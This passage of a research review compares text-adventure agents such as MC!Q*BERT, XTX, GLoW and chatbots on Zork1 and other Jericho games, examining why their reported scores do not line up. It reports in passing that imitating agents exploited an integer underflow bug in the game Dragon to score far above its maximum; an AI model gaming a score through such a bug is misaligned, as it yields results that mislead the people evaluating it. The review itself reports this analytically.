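### A game that repeats itself

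MC!Q\*BERT only works if the game is deterministic, or nearly so. A frozen policy has to lead to the same place each time, because the next policy in the chain was trained from there. If a character moves at random or a fight goes differently, the agent may end up somewhere the next policy wasn't trained on. Backtracking also requires the software to restore earlier states, which a person playing from start to finish doesn't need.

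The assumption seems safe for several of the test games. *TextWorld* (2018), a paper about a framework for text games, surveys existing games and lists Library, Detective, Balances and Deephome as having no randomness. According to Ammanabrolu and colleagues, Zork1 becomes partly random in its later stages, so the method could have trouble if it got much further. They suggest training a single policy to imitate the best route found, as the original Go-Explore does in its second phase so that its policy can handle randomness, but they left this for later work.

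The reliance on replaying a route also affects which scores are reported. Ammanabrolu and colleagues give only maximum scores for MC!Q\*BERT and GO!Q\*BERT "given their workings", but both maximums and averages for KG-A2C and Q\*BERT. The difference can be large. In Library, Q\*BERT has a maximum of 18 and an average of 10. Later comparisons sometimes mix the two. A table in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025) lists MC!Q\*BERT's maximum of 41.6 in Zork1 next to DRRN's average of 32.6.

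Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tuned the method on Zork1. They tried patience values from 1,000 to 6,000 and buffers of 10 to 60 states, then used the best settings for Zork1 in the other games. They did not tune Q\*BERT's own settings further. The score of 41.6 is therefore probably somewhat inflated, and the other eight games are a fairer test. The full agent has the highest score in four of them, ties in three and loses in Deephome.

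Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge the stronger assumption and propose comparing agents that make the same assumptions. This would put KG-A2C and Q\*BERT in one group, and MC!Q\*BERT and GO!Q\*BERT in another. Within its group, MC!Q\*BERT beats GO!Q\*BERT in seven games and ties in Balances and Temple. Its lead over KG-A2C in the same table is weaker evidence of how well it explores, because KG-A2C had to start every episode from the beginning.

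## How later agents handled the same games

Two years later, XTX (eXploit-Then-eXplore) made a much larger gain in Zork1, averaging 103.4 points compared with MC!Q\*BERT's maximum of 41.6. XTX also returns to a promising point and explores from there, but it gets back by playing the game again instead of restoring a saved state.

### Imitate first, then explore

*Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduced XTX, an agent that divides each episode into two parts. In the first part, XTX imitates its own best past play. It picks ten earlier play-throughs and trains a small Transformer network on them to predict each command from the current text and the two previous commands. To pick a play-through, XTX chooses a past score u with probability proportional to exp((u − μ)/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation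 of all scores seen so far, and strongly favors the shortest play-through with that score. It still picks lower scores sometimes, which keeps it from committing to one route that ends in a dead end.

Once the agent matches the best score among the ten, or has played for longer than the longest of them, a second policy takes over and has at least 50 steps to explore. This policy works like DRRN but also earns a bonus for commands it has rarely tried. A separate network uses the text before and after each command, o and o′, to predict which command the agent used. The bonus is −log p(a | o, o′), where p is the probability the network gave to the actual command a, so a lower probability gives a larger bonus. MC!Q\*BERT's bonus instead rewards new facts.

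The two policies overlap slightly. During the first part, the exploring policy picks each command with probability 1/(2T), where T is the episode's length limit. That comes to less than one exploratory command every two episodes on average. But XTX got completely stuck in Zork1 when Tuyls and colleagues removed this overlap.

They tested the pieces separately, with three runs each:

| Agent in Zork1 | Average | Maximum |
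|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 40.3 | 55.0 |
| Exploring policy only | 44.1 | 105.0 |
| Imitation, then random commands | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| XTX | 103.4 | 152.7 |

The exploring policy found a route that scored 105 points but could not repeat it reliably. Imitation followed by random commands, which Tuyls and colleagues consider the closest match to Go-Explore, did no better than DRRN. So in Zork1, an agent needs both a way to return to states it has already reached and a good way to explore from them.

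Returning matters more in the other games. Across all 12 games in the study, DRRN averaged 29.5% of the available points, imitation with random commands 49.2%, and XTX 56.3%. An integer underflow bug in the game Dragon inflated the averages of both imitating agents, which exploited it. XTX averaged 96.7 points there, although the game has only 25, and its overall average works out only if Dragon counts as a perfect score. Without Dragon, the three averages are about 33%, 45% and 52%, so most of the gain still comes from returning.

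Tuyls and colleagues credit the 2020 work with documenting Zork1's bottlenecks, including the dark cellar. They cite the February version, although the knowledge-graph bonus they describe did not appear until June. They also object that the method relies on a deterministic game or on restarting the simulator from chosen states, and MC!Q\*BERT does rely on both. XTX needs neither to find its way back, so they could also test it in a stochastic Zork1, where the same command can have different results and irrelevant sentences appear in the text. Its average score there was 67.7 and its maximum was 143.0. It still found good routes but repeated them less often.

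XTX still relies partly on the simulator. It chooses every command from Jericho's list of valid actions, which depends on saving and restoring the game.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Hausknecht and colleagues reported that DRRN averaged 32.6 in Zork1, and Tuyls and colleagues got an average of 40.3 when they reran it with a newer version of Jericho. DRRN's maximum in the rerun was 55, well above MC!Q\*BERT's 41.6, although DRRN has no knowledge graph, exploration bonus or backtracking.

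This doesn't mean that DRRN explores better, because it picks from a list of at most about fifty commands, while MC!Q\*BERT has to compose its own from templates. The maximum scores also aren't directly comparable. Tuyls and colleagues counted the best score in any training episode, even if it happened only once, while Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted the best score an agent reached consistently.

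The list of valid actions can also cap the score. Tuyls and colleagues found that it lacked some necessary commands in eight of their games, so they added these by hand from walkthroughs. They report XTX's results both ways, which allows a comparison with MC!Q\*BERT's maximum scores:

| Game | MC!Q\*BERT | XTX, original list | XTX, with added commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 10 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
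| Library | 19 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Ludicorp | 22.8 | 23.0 | 91.0 |
| Pentari | 58 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Deephome | 6 | 93.7 | 92.3 |

With the original list, XTX barely outperforms MC!Q\*BERT in the first three games. In Balances, every agent that Tuyls and colleagues tested had a maximum score of 10, as did every agent in the June 2020 comparison. Commands missing from the list probably explain much of this. Q\*BERT and MC!Q\*BERT can in principle compose commands that aren't on the list, but their training favors the templates that are on it. The ties in Balances are therefore weak evidence of which agent explores best.

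In Deephome, by contrast, XTX scored over 90 without any added commands, and DRRN, which had originally scored 1, averaged 57.9. The newer version of Jericho can't fully explain the higher scores, because RC-DQN, an agent that treats the game as a reading-comprehension task, still scored 1 in the same tests. But RC-DQN trained for 100,000 steps, while DRRN trained for 800,000.

### Q\*BERT against a memory of past successes

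*Case-Based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues, 2021) directly compares Q\*BERT with an agent that reuses commands that worked before. Whenever this agent scores, it stores its last three commands, each with a compact code for the relevant part of its knowledge graph. If more than 70% of a stored code matches a later situation, the agent tries the same command pattern with the objects at hand, so *kill orc with sword* might become *kill troll with sword*. If the result isn't a valid action, an ordinary neural network chooses instead.

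The best version averaged 44.3 in Zork1, compared with 33.6 for Q\*BERT. It also scored higher in six of Q\*BERT's other eight games, tied in Deephome and scored 0.1 lower in Temple. Its Zork1 average roughly matches the 44 points available up to the painting, so the agent probably got past the cellar regularly, and it did so without backtracking.

This comparison has the same weakness as the others, because Atzeni and colleagues copied Q\*BERT's scores from the 2020 paper and their own agent uses the list of valid actions when it plays. The widest gap is in Ztuu, where their agent scored 87.2 and Q\*BERT scored 5. But RC-DQN, which lacks this kind of memory, scored 79.1 there.

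Atzeni and colleagues tested the memory more fairly by adding it to several existing agents. In Zork1, it raised the score of BiKE, which combines a graph of the game with a graph of commonsense knowledge, from 39.5 to 44.3. It raised KG-A2C's score only from 34 to 34.2. KG-A2C is the closest of these agents to Q\*BERT, so these results give no reason to think that the memory alone would have got Q\*BERT out of the cellar.

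Their table also includes Singh and colleagues' agent, which averaged a score of 44.7 in Zork1. The agent combines DRRN with a small language model that was further trained on transcripts of people playing other games. Agents had begun to replace some trial and error with knowledge learned from text.

### Language models that return to promising states

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) presents GLoW. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, GLoW reached 73.0 points on Zork1 in 1,000 steps, compared with the 800,000 steps XTX used. GLoW stores what it learns in play-throughs and written notes, without changing the language model's weights.

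GLoW builds on Go-Explore and alternates between choosing a state and exploring from it:

1. It keeps the five best play-throughs so far. The language model reads them and picks out key states, noting for each the score already reached from it and how much more seems possible. A place where several good attempts failed can rate highly, because something valuable may lie beyond it.
2. The model chooses a stored state that fits this analysis, and GLoW replays the recorded commands to get there.
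3. It explores from that state up to three times, for 50 steps each. After each attempt, the model compares the results and notes which actions helped and why.

Kim and Hwang give the example of an attempt that reaches the cellar but fails at the troll because the player has no sword. The model marks the cellar as promising, and the notes from further attempts include advice to take the sword, although taking it earns no points. MC!Q\*BERT could find the lantern only by trial and error, while a language model can work out what was missing.

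GLoW replays commands, so like MC!Q\*BERT, it depends on the game being deterministic. The replayed commands don't seem to count toward the 1,000-step budget, since the exploration attempts alone use all of it.

Simpler language-model agents did well too. ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons briefly before each action, played 20 separate episodes and carried nothing from one to the next. Its best-episode score averaged 48.3 points over three runs, so the model probably gets past the grue without learning from earlier episodes. According to Kim and Hwang, earlier studies reported near-zero scores for language models on Jericho games. One of those studies was TALES, a 2025 suite of text adventures that Ammanabrolu helped create. Kim and Hwang attribute the improvement to showing the model the valid actions while still letting it type anything.

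That freedom may also explain GLoW's score of 73.7 on Ludicorp. In the tests by Tuyls and colleagues, no agent limited to Jericho's original list scored above 23, and Kim and Hwang don't mention adding commands by hand.

Returning to old states was again not enough by itself. Intelligent Go-Explore, which asks a language model which stored state looks most promising, scored slightly below ReAct in Zork1, at 44.3, but in Deephome it scored 71.3 to ReAct's 11.0. When Kim and Hwang removed all of GLoW's additions, its Zork1 score fell to 51.3. Removing only the comparison between attempts lowered the full agent's score to 70.0, but that difference means little given three runs and a spread of 13.6 points.

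The table lists the Zork1 scores and the conditions under which they were obtained. MC-LAVE and MC-DML are planning agents that search through many possible command sequences. MC-LAVE favors commands similar in meaning to ones that worked before, and MC-DML uses a language model to identify promising commands.

| Agent | Zork1 score | Kind of score | Game steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC!Q\*BERT | 41.6 | maximum | up to 16 million |
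| BiKE with case memory | 44.3 | average | 100,000 |
| MC-LAVE | 45.2 | as listed by Kim and Hwang | about 400,000 |
| MC-DML | 48.7 | as listed by Kim and Hwang | about 400,000 |
| GLoW | 73.0 | maximum | 1,000 |
| XTX | 103.4 | average | 800,000 |
| XTX | 152.7 | maximum | 800,000 |

Kim and Hwang compare GLoW's maximum scores with XTX's averages, which makes GLoW look stronger than it is. They write that GLoW beats XTX in Enchanter, by 61.7 to 52.0, but XTX's maximum there was 66.7, and its maximum was higher in all eight games that both agents played. XTX also had 800 times as many steps to find a good episode, so GLoW's advantage is that it needs far fewer steps.

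GLoW does not beat the 2020 agents in every game. It scored 30 in Pentari, where MC!Q\*BERT reached 58, and 310 in Detective, where MC!Q\*BERT reached 330.

### Chatbots with one attempt

GLoW still gets many attempts and a list of valid actions. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, gave chatbots neither. He connected versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to Zork1 and ran 40 games of up to 500 moves. Claude Opus 4.5 got the best score, about 75 of the 350 points, and the average was below 35. Neither a long prompt based on the game's manual nor extended reasoning made a visible difference.

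Although the long prompt warned about grues and the need for light, in one run Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through a maze and later entered a dark area without it. In another run, Claude dropped its treasures in the studio so that it could climb the chimney to the kitchen, a second way out from underground. It then reopened the trap door and went back down for them, and the door crashed shut behind it again. ChatGPT sometimes went back to reopen the mailbox it had already emptied.

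Gerrits takes such mistakes as signs that the models don't monitor their own thinking, but he had no human players for comparison. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht tested ten people new to Zork1, who averaged about 37 points. By that rough comparison, the chatbots' scores look ordinary, although their mistakes look less human.

Newer models have replaced every model in these two studies, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do at the end of 2026. Walkthroughs of Zork1 may also be in the training data, which could have raised the scores. Gerrits thinks the low scores suggest that the models got little or no help from walkthroughs. But in the maze, Claude's reasoning included the remark that "the maze in Zork I has a specific solution", so it had at least some knowledge of the game. GPT-4.1-mini may have had the same advantage in GLoW.

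A newly written game avoids this problem because no walkthrough exists for the model to remember. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, the blogger derekjames describes a ten-room game he made, in which the player must turn a crank to rotate a room and open new passages. His later post, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, reports that his agent had solved it for the first time. The result covers only one small game.

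For published games, results still depend on the software around the model. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Text Adventure Game Playing on Jericho* listed an agent called APEX at 73 in Zork1, level with GLoW. It listed Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its failures, at 59.8, while Kim and Hwang got 48.0 with the same method.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, try to remove this source of variation. They argue that memory aids, pathfinding tools and notepads make it hard to tell what the model contributes. Their benchmark uses 25 Infocom games, which can take people more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* page. It allows no external tools, so Q\*BERT's knowledge graph and GLoW's archive would both count as outside help. *TextQuests* measures what a model can keep track of by itself, whereas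 the 2020 work examined what kind of memory and exploration an agent should have.

### What came from the 2020 work

Returning to promising states is the part of MC!Q\*BERT's approach that most clearly persists in later agents, but later researchers mostly took the idea from elsewhere. Kim and Hwang credit Go-Explore, which also predates MC!Q\*BERT, and don't cite the MC!Q\*BERT paper. Tuyls and colleagues cite the paper for its account of bottlenecks. They replaced its chain of frozen policies with a single policy that they repeatedly retrain by imitation.

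XTX also keeps a reward for novelty. This bonus comes from earlier research on curiosity, in which an agent earns a reward when its predictions fail, and does not use a knowledge graph.

The graph influenced later work more directly, though mainly through KG-A2C. Atzeni and colleagues follow KG-A2C in representing the game as a graph, and they ran it to collect the examples on which they first trained their agent's memory. Q\*BERT appears in their paper only as a baseline. None of the later agents described here builds its graph by asking ALBERT questions. The language-model agents read the game's text directly and keep notes in ordinary language.

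Some recent agents keep an explicit record much like Q\*BERT's, though there is no sign that they drew on it. The agent built by derekjames updates a map and a list of hypotheses at every step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that wrote down the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments in its own shorthand. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra worked out for itself what to record, whereas Ammanabrolu and colleagues fixed Q\*BERT's questions and the rules for its graph in advance.
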